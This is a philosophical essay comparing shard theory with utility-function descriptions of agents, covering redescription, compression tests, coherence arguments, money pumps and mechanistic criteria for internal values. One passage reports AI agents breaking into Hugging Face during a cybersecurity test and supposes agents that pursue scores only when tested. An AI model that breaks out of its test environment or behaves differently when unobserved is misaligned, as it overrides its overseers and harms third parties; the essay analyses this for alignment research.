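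We can compare how much each description rules out. If we fix ten outcomes and two contexts in advance, a full record of an agent's choices between pairs of outcomes has 90 entries, 45 for each context. About one possible record in 94 trillion fits a separate ranking for each context. Far fewer fit a single ranking, because the agent must also choose the same way in both contexts. If the agent's choices fit a single ranking, we should prefer that description. If they fit only separate rankings, shard theorists have made a risky prediction that turned out to be correct.

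Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating every circumstance as a frame. For example, when a matchmaker chooses a man for a particular woman, changing the woman changes the outcome itself. Similarly, a change in the weather changes the outcome for the coffee drinker.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, handle both kinds of case. They list properties that might matter to the agent, such as being big or being polite to take. The agent has one fixed ranking of bundles of properties, but which properties it cares about can change with the context. In one of their examples, William avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise takes the largest. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If someone adds a small pear covered in chocolate, the smell makes him forget to be polite, and he takes the banana.

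A rule about contexts keeps this explanation from fitting any behavior whatsoever. If two contexts have the same listed properties, William must care about the same things in both. Anyone who claims that his motives changed between two baskets therefore has to point to a difference between them. The explanation also covers baskets he has never seen. For instance, it implies that any other chocolate-covered fruit would make him just as greedy. Dietrich and List warn against listing every logically possible property, since a long enough list would let us explain anything.

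They apply the same standard to utility theory. They say the claim that someone chooses by a single preference ordering is falsifiable, at least once we have fixed the set of options. They also object to the suggestion that we redefine the options as whatever the agent perceives. One reason is that we don't know what the agent perceives until we have seen it choose. Another is that the same slice of cake can be the largest on one plate and the second-largest on another, and if we call it two different slices, we lose the fact that it is the same slice.

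### Triggers that come from past reinforcement

Shard theory also ties each value's triggers to the situations that formed it, which these theories of choice do not. In a comment on Udell's overview, Turner argued that this limits what shard theorists can claim. Experimenters have used an authoritative man in a lab coat to get people to obey cruel orders. Turner's explanation is that people have often been rewarded for deferring to such figures, so the man's presence activates their habits of deference. If ordinary people became especially obedient around chihuahuas, that would be a serious problem for shard theory.

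This does exclude something, but the example is a weak test because it was already well known that people defer to authority more than to small dogs, and almost any theory of obedience would predict it. A better test would vary the history of reinforcement. We could train two copies of an AI system and reward only one of them for deferring to instructions when a chihuahua is in view. Shard theory predicts that this copy will also be more deferential around chihuahuas in new tasks. If it is, that would mainly support the claim about learning. A critic could accept that claim and still say that the system learned a utility function in which chihuahuas matter.

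Shard theorists also need to say how strongly each value acts and what happens when several are active. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a forum post sympathetic to shard theory, says the theory has no way to quantify its concepts, which makes any particular explanation hard to prove wrong. The post suggests giving each shard a number of bids in each context. In its example, an agent has one shard for eating doughnuts and another for being thin. A doughnut in the next room gives the doughnut shard 5 bids and the thinness shard 1. A mirror gives the doughnut shard 1 bid and the thinness shard 10.

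The post leaves open whether bids from different contexts should be added or multiplied, and this can change the prediction. Suppose the agent is in a room with a mirror, there are doughnuts in two neighbouring rooms, and each doughnut counts in full. If we add the bids, the doughnut shard has 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 and the thinness shard has 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, so the agent stays away from the doughnuts. If we multiply them, the doughnut shard has 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 and the thinness shard has 1 × 1 × 10 = 10, so the agent goes to get one. A shard theorist who chose a rule beforehand would therefore be making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

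The discussion below the post mentions two results that would refute a shard model of a particular agent. We might find no consistent rule that maps contexts to bids and predicts what the agent does. Or the only rules that predict its behavior might not compress our observations, for instance because they list every situation with the agent's move.

### A penalty for complexity

Both sides can use compression as a test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses it to decide whether an observer should describe a system as an agent or as a "device". A device description specifies how the system responds to each input, while an agent description specifies what function it optimises. The observer first gives each kind of description a probability of one half, then updates by Bayes' rule on what the system does. Within each kind, the general version of the method gives shorter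 descriptions a higher starting probability.

Sometimes the two descriptions are about equally simple. We can say that a thermostat starts heating when the temperature falls below a set level, or that it tries to keep the temperature near that level. But AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that proposes moves in the board game Go, is much simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win than as a device made up of a huge list of numbers. This is true even though the network can play well without searching ahead.

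Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, each move can depend on the previous move and on what is in front of the triangle. In the agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Each description's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 7 points means the path was about 1,100 times as probable under the better description.

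| What the triangle does | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that can switch goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | – |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | – |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | – |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | – |

The random path resembles Shah's robot. Assuming that each of the four moves is equally likely gives a score of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either description's score. So neither description is worth using for a twitching robot, although both can fit it.

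The path that changes direction is the most relevant one for shard theory. Describing its source as a device fits this path better than describing it as an agent with one fixed goal, but describing it as an agent that can switch goals fits far better than either. Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch at any step, but they penalize each switch by making switches less likely as time passes. The switching description fits best even with this penalty, which supports the idea that an agent can have goals without having the same goal all the time.

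The result has limits. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the result is evidence only about how the test behaves, not about what trained systems are like. The fixed-goal description was also limited to four very simple utility functions. And the switching agent may change goals at any moment for no reason, whereas a shard theorist would have to say what triggers each change. If the trigger were visible, a model that included it could predict the switches and should score better over a long enough path.

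If we penalize complexity, the function U(h, a) has little to offer. We have to write out the policy to write out the function, so the function can hardly be shorter than a direct description of the policy. A shard model that lists a separate value for every situation has the same defect.

The size of the penalty is partly up to us. When we describe AlphaGo as wanting to win, we leave out the computation it uses to find good moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we penalize devices for computing time but don't penalize agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the utility function twice to compensate.

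*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a deeper problem. If an agent maximises some function U, we can also describe it as minimising −U. This description fits exactly the same behaviour and is barely longer, but it gives the agent the opposite preferences. We normally reject it because we assume that agents try to get what they want, but we can't rely on that assumption if an agent may be irrational. William's case raises the same difficulty in a milder form. It takes one sentence to say that he stops caring about politeness when he smells chocolate, and also one sentence to say that he cares about it all along but chocolate makes him act against his own preferences.

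### When both descriptions pass

These tests count heavily against the most general form of the redescription charge. U(h, a) restates shard theory, but it restates every rival theory equally well, including those that predict the opposite behaviour. Being able to write it down therefore gives us no reason to think that shard theory in particular is empty. This reply doesn't defend values that shard theorists infer from each choice after the fact, because Kalai and colleagues' theorem shows that those are just as easy to find.

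Context-dependent values describe an agent better when an observable change reverses how it ranks outcomes we defined beforehand, as in the example of good and bad moods. If the same few numbers predict what the agent will do in new contexts, as they do for the coffee drinker, a single utility function is the better description.

The tests can't distinguish between two descriptions that include the same contexts and make the same predictions. In Dietrich and List's theory, for example, we can say that William's preferences between fruits change when there is chocolate in the basket. We can also say that his preferences never change, but are between fruits as he perceives them, and chocolate changes what he perceives. The two statements are mathematically equivalent. Both imply that he will take the apple from the first basket and the banana from the second, and their predictions are also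 the same for every other basket we could offer him.

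## What coherence arguments require, and of which preferences

Some critics of shard theory argue that a sufficiently capable agent will come to rank outcomes in one consistent way, so values that change with the situation are a flaw it will outgrow. This goes further than saying that such values can be redescribed as a utility function, because it predicts how agents will behave and could turn out to be false. Its main support comes from coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose preferences break certain rules will accept a needless loss.

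Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the version of the coherence argument that Shah and many others have responded to. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) quotes his summary of it. Yudkowsky argues that agents that break the rules of probability theory or decision theory act in ways that defeat their own aims or are worse than an available alternative. Some of these mistakes are so easy to compute that a person could predict them. He reasons that optimisation strong and general enough to remove behaviour with an easily found, better alternative will remove these mistakes too. So, other things being equal, we shouldn't be able to predict any particular violation in an agent produced this way, though the agent might still break the rules in ways too subtle for us to notice.

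Money pumps show the kind of mistake he has in mind. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. They start with an apple. A trader sells them a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. They have an apple again but are three cents poorer. After a hundred rounds they have lost $3. Refusing any one of the three swaps would stop the loss, so a process that rewards keeping money should easily correct the mistake.

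The argument applies only to agents shaped by strong optimisation. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75% that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure. He acknowledged that engineers might instead build a powerful system by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power, and then stop it from improving itself. Such a system might keep preferences that a trader could exploit.

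### A round trip between three cities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one time, between lotteries over outcomes, only one of which can happen. It doesn't require those preferences to stay the same afterwards. For example, it allows someone who has just won a million dollars to care less about the next prize. Yudkowsky's argument is about what agents do over time, so Ngo considers two definitions of an outcome for an agent that chooses repeatedly.

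On one definition, outcomes are world-states. Every choice is a choice between lotteries over the states that might come next, and the agent is coherent if one utility function fits all its choices. The utility of a state s has two parts:

U(s) = v(s) + the expected utility of the next state, if the agent acts as well as possible

Here v(s) is a fixed value for being in state s. Equations of this form, called Bellman equations, are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards.

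Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose that it starts with $1,000, that it could have stayed put each time, and that it strictly preferred to move. Its choices then imply:

U(San Francisco, $1,000) < U(San Jose, $950) < U(Berkeley, $900) < U(San Francisco, $850)

The agent is back where it began with $150 less. A utility function over world-states could fit its choices only if it preferred this to being there with all its money, so none fits if it prefers more money to less. The example depends on the agent valuing money, which stands for anything it cares about. An agent that didn't care about money would lose nothing by its own standards.

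If each city has a fixed value, going round all three can't beat staying in the best one, even if the agent enjoys them all and travel is free. Suppose a day in San Francisco is worth 5, a day in San Jose 4 and a day in Berkeley 3. An agent that keeps going round averages 4 a day, while one that stays in San Francisco gets 5. To justify going round, we would have to let a city's value depend on where the agent has been lately, which is a fact about its history.

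Ngo's other definition takes whole histories as the outcomes. The agent may prefer histories in which it goes round the three cities to histories in which it stays at home. On this definition no series of choices can be incoherent, because we can always give the highest utility to the history that occurred, as in Shah's construction. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts article on coherence as a force, makes the same point with a holiday. A traveller pays an airline to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home, so the airline has not pumped them for money.

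Yudkowsky uses circular travel as an example of incoherence, so Ngo concludes that he can't have meant preferences over histories. But no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over world-states. In the post now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah likewise finds no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be over states. Anyone who uses the travel example to argue that an agent is incoherent has to defend that assumption separately.

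### What world-states leave out

Some reasonable goals can't be expressed as preferences over world-states. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded. By 2700, every record of who read the book in 2300 may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested another example to Ngo, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. They wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

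Moral rules often concern histories too. Someone who refuses to break a promise cares about what they said earlier, as well as how things turn out. Ngo thinks that people care about histories when they follow such rules or try to act virtuously, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. If so, many ordinary people would be incoherent under a definition that counts only world-states, for reasons that have nothing to do with wasting money.

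One could object that the present state of the universe determines its past, since the basic laws of physics appear to be reversible. Every past reading of the book would have left some trace in the positions of particles. Ngo replies that predictions about AI shouldn't depend on physics at that scale. And if the present state does record the whole past, preferences over states become as permissive as preferences over histories and have the same problems.

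A related difficulty arises even without appealing to particles. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are slightly older, remember the journey and may have caught the sun. San Francisco before the trip and after it are different world-states, so a utility function over states can rank the later one higher. This is the fine individuation that Dreier warned about, and it again makes every series of choices coherent.

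In everyday life we ignore most of these differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that their preferences are inconsistent, not that they wanted an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one. But the theorem doesn't rule out caring about that memory, and sometimes a memory matters a great deal. For example, a traveller who goes to a bad town and comes straight back may have learned something worth far more than the fare.

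In a later version of the post, Ngo pointed out that even if we count the two San Franciscos as the same, an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. To rule this out, we have to assume that the agent cares about something.

Ngo had also considered an objection he thought less important, that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. A person may come to want to be a rock star, or their wants may change after blackmail or a brain injury. He expects this to happen less to very capable agents, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it loses if its wants change. He later wrote that he no longer trusted his two definitions but still stood by the argument overall.

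Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky's claim is substantive only if we group outcomes by the features people find important and leave out goals that extend over time. The standard arguments don't justify grouping outcomes that way. He preferred to ask whether an agent looks goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgement and doesn't exclude goals that people really have.

### Outcomes that training distinguishes

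A commenter under Ngo's post proposed a way to group histories into outcomes without relying on human judgement. Optimisation processes, such as evolution, AI training or a company improving its product, respond to some differences between histories and not others. The commenter would count two histories as the same outcome if no such process is likely to distinguish between them.

This proposal deals with the robot that twitches at random. No optimisation process is likely to care whether the robot twitches left-right-left or right-left-right, so histories that differ only in this way count as the same outcome. A utility function over these coarser outcomes can't rate the robot's actual twitches above the alternatives, which rules out U(h, a). The proposal still allows the author's thousand-year goal, provided that some optimisation process cares about it, because coarse outcomes don't have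 to be world-states.

Ngo answered that the coherence argument adds little if we're going to argue from facts about which goals agents are likely to have. This seems to underrate the argument. Knowing what a process selects for isn't enough to conclude that its products will avoid circular trades, and the coherence argument supplies the missing step. But we can't use it to work out which differences the process responds to.

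Yudkowsky defended his argument in a comment under Shah's post in 2026. He wrote that strategies that go in circles will score worse in almost any environment where reinforcement learning grades later outcomes. He thinks the same is true of living things, and that this is why animals mostly act as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove it. The three-cent pump was his theoretical argument, and he expected training to have this effect in practice.

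Yudkowsky cited a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. He argued that arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have made the agents too incoherent to break out, and that the attack succeeded because training had not left them with such preferences.

The attack is good evidence that trained systems can take many steps towards one result. It is much weaker evidence that they rank outcomes the same way across situations. An agent whose desire for high scores is active only during tests could carry out the same attack. To tell the two apart, we would have to know what these agents do when nobody is scoring them.

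One reply to Yudkowsky divided the argument into two parts. The first has to explain why the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that does care about them will tend to do things that help with almost any aim, such as gathering resources. Coherence arguments belong to the second part. They don't show that an agent cares about outcomes, since an agent could want to avoid all planning and act at random, and could satisfy that want perfectly.

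Yudkowsky's remarks about training offer a reason for the first part, as the reply acknowledged. Developers already reward AI systems for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. The commenter thought that we should strongly expect powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but that no theorem guarantees this. The two therefore make similar predictions but disagree about how much remains unproved.

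Shah's position is compatible with much of this. In his post, he argues against the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, but not against the separate claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He agreed that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that twitches at random. About a year later he wrote that he had come to think reinforcement learning with neural networks was more likely to produce advanced AI, and that this made him think powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed. He still thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem did not support that prediction.

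Part of the disagreement in the comments was about what "coherence arguments" should mean. One participant wanted the term to cover the whole case, including the predictions about training, while another wanted it to cover only the step from caring about outcomes to maximising utility. Coherence arguments in the wider sense often do imply goal-directed behaviour, but in the narrower sense they must be combined with facts about how an agent came to be.

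### When losses matter to the agent

The commenter who replied to Yudkowsky also described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They want the prices to show funny numbers such as 69, and don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money. Suppose a share normally trades at 50. One pupil bids it up to 69, and a classmate sells to them at that price and buys the share back later at 50. The classmate has the share again and 19 more in pretend money, and anyone could repeat this.

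Another participant objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that pupils who kept theirs would then set the prices. This is a good reply because it doesn't assume that anyone cares about money for its own sake. A pupil who wants to see 69 on the board tomorrow will need money tomorrow, so they have a reason to stop wasting it today. The reply fails if the lesson ends before the money runs out, or if the teacher tops up every account in the morning. A loss puts pressure on an agent to change only when it reduces something that the agent, or whoever controls the agent, will need later.

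AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes gives three arguments for expecting AI to care ruthlessly about consequences: external competition, internal competition and training. He thinks all three are broadly right. The classroom objection is a case of external competition, because the market rewards pupils who keep their money. Yudkowsky's comment is a training argument. Internal competition would happen inside the agent as it reflects on its conflicting desires, and it raises the separate question of whether context-dependent values merge into one utility function.

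These reasons have different implications for shard theory. An agent competing for money or computing power is worse off if it wastes them, whatever its final goals. Training discourages only behaviour that lowers the agent's reward. Suppose developers reward an assistant for short answers to casual questions and thorough answers to medical ones. This would train it to value brevity in one context and detail in the other, and it would score worse if it treated both the same way. By the commenter's definition, a short casual answer and a short medical answer are different outcomes, because training rewards them differently. So an agent can be fully coherent about everything that affects its reward in training and still have values that depend on the situation.

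### Pressure without proof

In her article for AI Impacts, Grace objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while predictions about AI concern what is likely. Coherence arguments could make some behaviour much more probable without making any behaviour impossible.

She describes three ways this could happen. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and reform them. Its designers, or the process that selects it, may make it more coherent because they want it to succeed. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to think about a theorem, because the wasted money or effort is enough of an incentive.

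One of her examples is a software assistant that buys someone a gym membership. It agrees to a basic membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes. Then it accepts $1 off in return for limiting its user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, which were the only thing the upgrade added. The assistant has wasted at least $1 a week.

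We could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Grace instead supposes that it wants a membership, prefers a better one, and wants its user to have money, but weighs these differently in each comparison. Its preference for its user to have money then gives it a reason to change. So whether the pressure applies depends on the agent's actual preferences, and we can't find out merely by showing that some utility function fits its purchases.

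Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that will sometimes trade a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start wanting the exact sequence of trades it has already made. It will then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives, each of whom undoes some of the last one's work.

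This makes an agent unlikely to end up with U(h, a), even though U(h, a) is coherent. But Grace's reasoning is a set of plausible guesses about how agents reform themselves, and she presents it that way. She adds that we don't know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still make the inconsistent choices Allais described. Computers might become coherent much faster, since they have already overtaken evolution in other respects. Or something about human life might have rewarded inconsistency. She leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

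In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales examined a stronger version of the argument. On this version, advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and an agent can do so only by acting as if it maximised expected utility. He concluded that the argument fails, but thought that understanding why helps us model advanced AI.

One weakness of coherence arguments is that an agent can be exploitable without ever being exploited. A person with circular preferences over apples, bananas and cherries loses nothing if no trader ever offers all three swaps. Shah notes that an agent might leave a flaw in place because fixing it isn't worth the trouble. An agent that expects to lose three cents to a flaw shouldn't spend $100 finding and removing it. We should therefore expect agents to be most coherent about choices they face often and could lose a lot by getting wrong.

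A system can be highly skilled in one area without having a utility function that extends beyond it. Chess programs rank positions well enough to play far better than people, and they don't need to rank every state of the world to do so. A program that considers only legal moves will never try to distract its opponent, even if that would win it more games, and it chooses moves without considering money it could save or resources it could gather.

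### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the hardest of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions to defend with a money pump. It requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A museum curator might have no preference between a painting and a manuscript, and still have none after someone adds $100 to the painting. Her preferences are then incomplete, because if she were indifferent, any improvement to one option would make her prefer it, and she would take the painting with the $100.

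A trader could try to exploit her as follows:

| Step | She gives up | She receives | Why she may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Painting and $100 | Manuscript | No preference between them |
| 2 | Manuscript | Painting | No preference between them |

The curator ends up with the painting but without the $100. This money pump is weaker than the one with fruit, where the person with circular preferences wants every swap and pays for it. The curator merely doesn't mind either swap, so she could refuse one without acting against any of her preferences.

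In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems of the kind that arguments about AI need. He went through the results people had cited and found that none of them shows an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, establishes what follows if preferences meet the four conditions, but not that violating them harms the agent.

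Thornley also gave a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences. The agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After the first swap, the curator has turned down the painting with $100. She likes the painting alone less than that, so she refuses the second swap and keeps the manuscript. She avoids the loss and still has no preference between the manuscript and the painting.

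The rule makes her choices depend on her history. She has to refuse to swap the manuscript for the painting, but another curator with the same preferences, who has had the manuscript all along, may accept the same offer. An agent that followed a fixed ranking of world-states couldn't treat the two cases differently unless it counted its memories as part of the state.

So the rule protects an agent only if it keeps track of its past choices. If the curator forgets what she gave up, she may accept both swaps and lose the $100. A training process that grades her total wealth over many swaps would then push her either to remember more or to settle on a ranking.

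A critic could also say that the curator now behaves just as if her preferences were complete. She gave up the painting and $100 for the manuscript, then kept the manuscript when offered the painting. Both choices fit a ranking that puts the manuscript first, the painting with $100 second and the painting alone last. But if she starts again on other days, with different objects of the same kind and nothing yet turned down, she may take a manuscript over a painting with $100 on Monday and a painting over a manuscript on Tuesday. If the days are separate and objects of each kind are alike to her, no ranking that favours more money fits both choices.

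A more serious answer is that the curator can miss gains. Suppose she keeps what she has when she has no preference. On Monday she refuses an offer of three manuscripts for one painting, and on Tuesday she refuses three paintings for one manuscript. If she had accepted both, she would have two more paintings and two more manuscripts. Thornley's rule doesn't help, because she doesn't consider her original collection worse than either offer she turned down.

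A curator with a fixed rate of exchange would never refuse both offers. Suppose a manuscript is worth t paintings to her. She gains from Monday's offer if t is more than 1/3, and from Tuesday's if t is less than 3. At least one of these is true for any t, and she accepts both offers if t is between 1/3 and 3. The curator with incomplete preferences could also accept both if she knew on Monday what was coming on Tuesday, because she prefers having more of everything. She has a reason to adopt a fixed rate when she expects many offers but can't foresee what they will be.

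This doesn't refute Thornley, because although the curator gives up gains she could have had, no series of trades leaves her worse off than she started. But the case does show that avoiding sure losses is a low standard, and that strong optimisation might require more. The pressure to fill the gaps depends on how often such offers come and how well the agent can plan for them.

### Applying the arguments to context-dependent values

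Coherence arguments support a conditional claim. If an agent cares about the same outcomes when the context changes, and it repeatedly faces chances to lose what it cares about, then there is reason to prevent those losses. The agent might change itself, or the people or processes that shape it might change it. The arguments don't require an agent to rank every pair of outcomes, or to care only about how the world turns out.

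The dog-and-diamond agent can meet these conditions. Suppose that at work it values a unit of dog care at five diamonds, no matter when the care will take place, and that at home it values the same unit at a fifth of a diamond. At work, a trader sells it a voucher for one unit of dog care, usable at any time, for four diamonds. The agent goes home before using the voucher, and the trader buys the voucher back for one diamond. The agent has lost three diamonds and gained nothing. If this happens every day, it will lose 21 diamonds a week.

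An agent like the coffee drinker would not be exploited this way. It values dog care *at work* more than diamonds, and it knows this at home too. It would buy the voucher only to use it at work, so it would have nothing to sell in the evening. Grace makes a similar point about an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. That agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because its preferences don't conflict.

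An agent with context-dependent values might still face outside pressure to change. In Grace's example, you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI system buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You and the system could have done better together, so you have a reason to change it. A developer who wants the dog-and-diamond agent to maximise its daily totals has the same reason, even if the agent is content. That reason disappears if the developer wants dogs at work and diamonds at home.

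Thornley's rule can protect the agent that does lose diamonds. If it sold the voucher, it would have no voucher and three fewer diamonds than it had that morning, and it prefers more diamonds to fewer in both places. Since it turned down its morning position when it bought the voucher, it should refuse to sell. It then keeps a voucher that it doesn't much want at home, but it stops the pump without giving its two values a common exchange rate.

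Pope and Turner's shoppers protect themselves in another way, by avoiding the sweets aisle. They walk slightly farther, and the value that sweets would have triggered stays as strong as before. An agent under pressure to be coherent could do the same on a larger scale by controlling which contexts it enters; the dog-and-diamond agent, for example, could leave its wallet at home.

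## The view that the question is about internal representation and causes

An agent that leaves its wallet at home may never lose another diamond. Its choices might then fit a single utility function, although its two values conflict as much as they did before. That is enough for the agent to have a utility function on the behavioural reading, but not on the mechanistic reading, because leaving a wallet at home doesn't put a utility function inside the agent. People who favour the mechanistic reading can accept that some function always fits the choices. They answer the redescription charge by saying that the dispute was about what produces those choices.

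In her article for AI Impacts, Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting in the car. The other couple want to go out, but one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, so their behaviour is the same, but we expect the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Grace thinks a single agent can also contain conflicting mechanisms, and that the conflict can lead it to change even if its behaviour already looks coherent.

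### Ngo's complaint

Ngo replied in a comment under the article. He used "behavioural EU-maximisation" to mean the idea that we define a utility function purely from an agent's behaviour. Shah had shown that this idea applies to every agent, so it can't tell us which agents pursue goals. Grace had tried to avoid the problem by saying that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has. But in a footnote she suggested that whether something counts as a preference depends on whether it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this is another behavioural definition, so Shah's criticism still applies.

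In the same discussion, Grace argued that anything that "weakly has goals", meaning that it has some drive towards something at least sometimes, has reason to become an expected utility maximiser. Ngo replied that he didn't know what this meant, and doubted that anyone else did, because nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser.

Ngo compared utility to the health points in computer games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. People also die if they take too much damage, but that doesn't tell us what a person's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the idea could still be very useful, because if similar injuries always took away about the same number of points, doctors could use the points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed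 that this would be valuable, but said the points would be a poor guide for someone designing an artificial liver, who has to understand cells, tissues and digestion. He thinks people who use utilities to reason about how to design advanced AI make the same mistake.

Adam Shimi suggested keeping utility functions but restricting which ones count, using what we know about how agents think. Ngo was doubtful, pointing out that an earlier era of AI research had tried to match internal concepts to mathematical formalisms and failed badly, though he granted that the comparison was loose.

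Ngo's complaint is also a problem for the mechanistic reading. He thinks cognitive science can't yet define preferences without referring to behaviour, so anyone who says an agent "really" has a utility function inside it needs to explain what to look for. We can give that explanation for very simple machines.

### Two machines that make the same choices

Suppose two machines get the same offers as the dog-and-diamond agent: 4 diamonds or 1 unit of dog care at work, and 1 diamond or 4 units of dog care at home. Unlike that agent, both machines take the larger amount, so they choose diamonds at work and dog care at home. A utility function that adds up diamonds and units of dog care fits both machines' choices.

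Machine A stores a value of 1 for diamonds and a value of 1 for dogs. It multiplies the amount of each on offer by its stored value and takes the option with the higher score. Machine B has one rule to take diamonds at work and another to take dogs at home. We can tell the machines apart by changing the situation at work or changing the machines themselves.

| Change | Machine A at work | Machine B at work |
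|---|---|---|
| None | 4 against 1, takes diamonds | Takes diamonds |
| Dog care on offer rises from 1 to 6 | 4 against 6, takes dogs | Takes diamonds |
| Offer restored, stored diamond value cut to 0.2 | 0.8 against 1, takes dogs | Has no such value to cut |

Raising the offer to 6 shows that B doesn't value the two goods equally, but its choices so far still fit a fixed exchange rate of 2 units of dog care per diamond. At that rate, the 4 diamonds at work are worth 8 units, which is more than 6, and the diamond at home is worth 2, which is less than 4. But if we raise the dog care at work to 17 units, B still takes the diamonds, and no fixed rate fits. A diamond would have to be worth more than 4.25 units at work and less than 4 at home.

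So far we have only needed to watch what the machines choose, but for the last row of the table we also need to look inside them. A third machine, C, shows why this matters. It stores an entry for every offer of 0 to 9 diamonds against 0 to 9 units of dog care. Each of its 100 entries names the larger amount, or dogs if there is a tie. If A also takes dogs when there is a tie, A and C choose the same way on every offer in this range. But a single edit to A's diamond value affects its choices throughout the range. To make the same change in C's behavior, we would have to rewrite 32 entries.

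These machines suggest four conditions for saying that a utility function is present inside an agent:

- Some part of the agent encodes how much it values different outcomes, and we can identify that part without relying only on the choices we want to explain.
- The agent uses the same part in different situations, including new ones.
- Changing that part changes the agent's choices in the way the function predicts, and leaves its beliefs and skills as they were.
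- The outcomes concern the world as the agent represents it.

The third condition requires a specific change in behaviour. A may stop choosing diamonds if we damage its camera, but we learn nothing about its values from that. Cutting the diamond value to 0.2 should make A refuse 4 diamonds for 1 unit of dog care but still accept 6, since 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. If A refuses 6 as well, we have probably changed something else.

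An edit can also fail to change a choice that does depend on the edited number. Suppose A keeps two copies of its diamond value and uses their average. If we cut one copy to 0.2, the average is 0.6, the 4 diamonds score 2.4, and A's choice at work stays the same. We might wrongly conclude that the choice didn't depend on the number we edited.

Beliefs have to stay fixed because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose one machine gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values staying dry in the rain at 2. Another gives rain a probability of 1/4 and values staying dry at 4. An umbrella has an expected benefit of 1 for both, so both carry one whenever the trouble of carrying it is less than 1. If we set both machines' probability of rain to 1/10, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so only the second takes an umbrella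 when the trouble of carrying it is 0.3. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft philosophy paper, makes the general point that two models can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

Context-dependent values have to pass similar tests. If B's rule for work is a separate cause of its choices, reversing that rule should make B take dogs at work without changing its choice at home, and B passes this test. In a trained agent, a shard theorist would need to find the parts that play the role of these rules, which is much harder than naming two values after watching the agent choose.

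### An objective that says nothing about goals

The fourth condition, that the outcomes concern the world, excludes some functions that describe a system's inner workings very well, such as Pope's energy functions. In his AXRP interview, Pope explained that machine learning researchers sometimes analyse a neural network by replacing it with a procedure that searches for the output with the lowest score on such a function. He said the replacement can behave exactly like the network.

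One example is the ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) uses the known fact that a ReLU can be described as a minimiser, which returns the non-negative number closest to its input. For an input of −3 it returns 0, and for an input of 2 it returns 2. This description is exact, but it would be odd to say that the ReLU wants its output to be close to its input.

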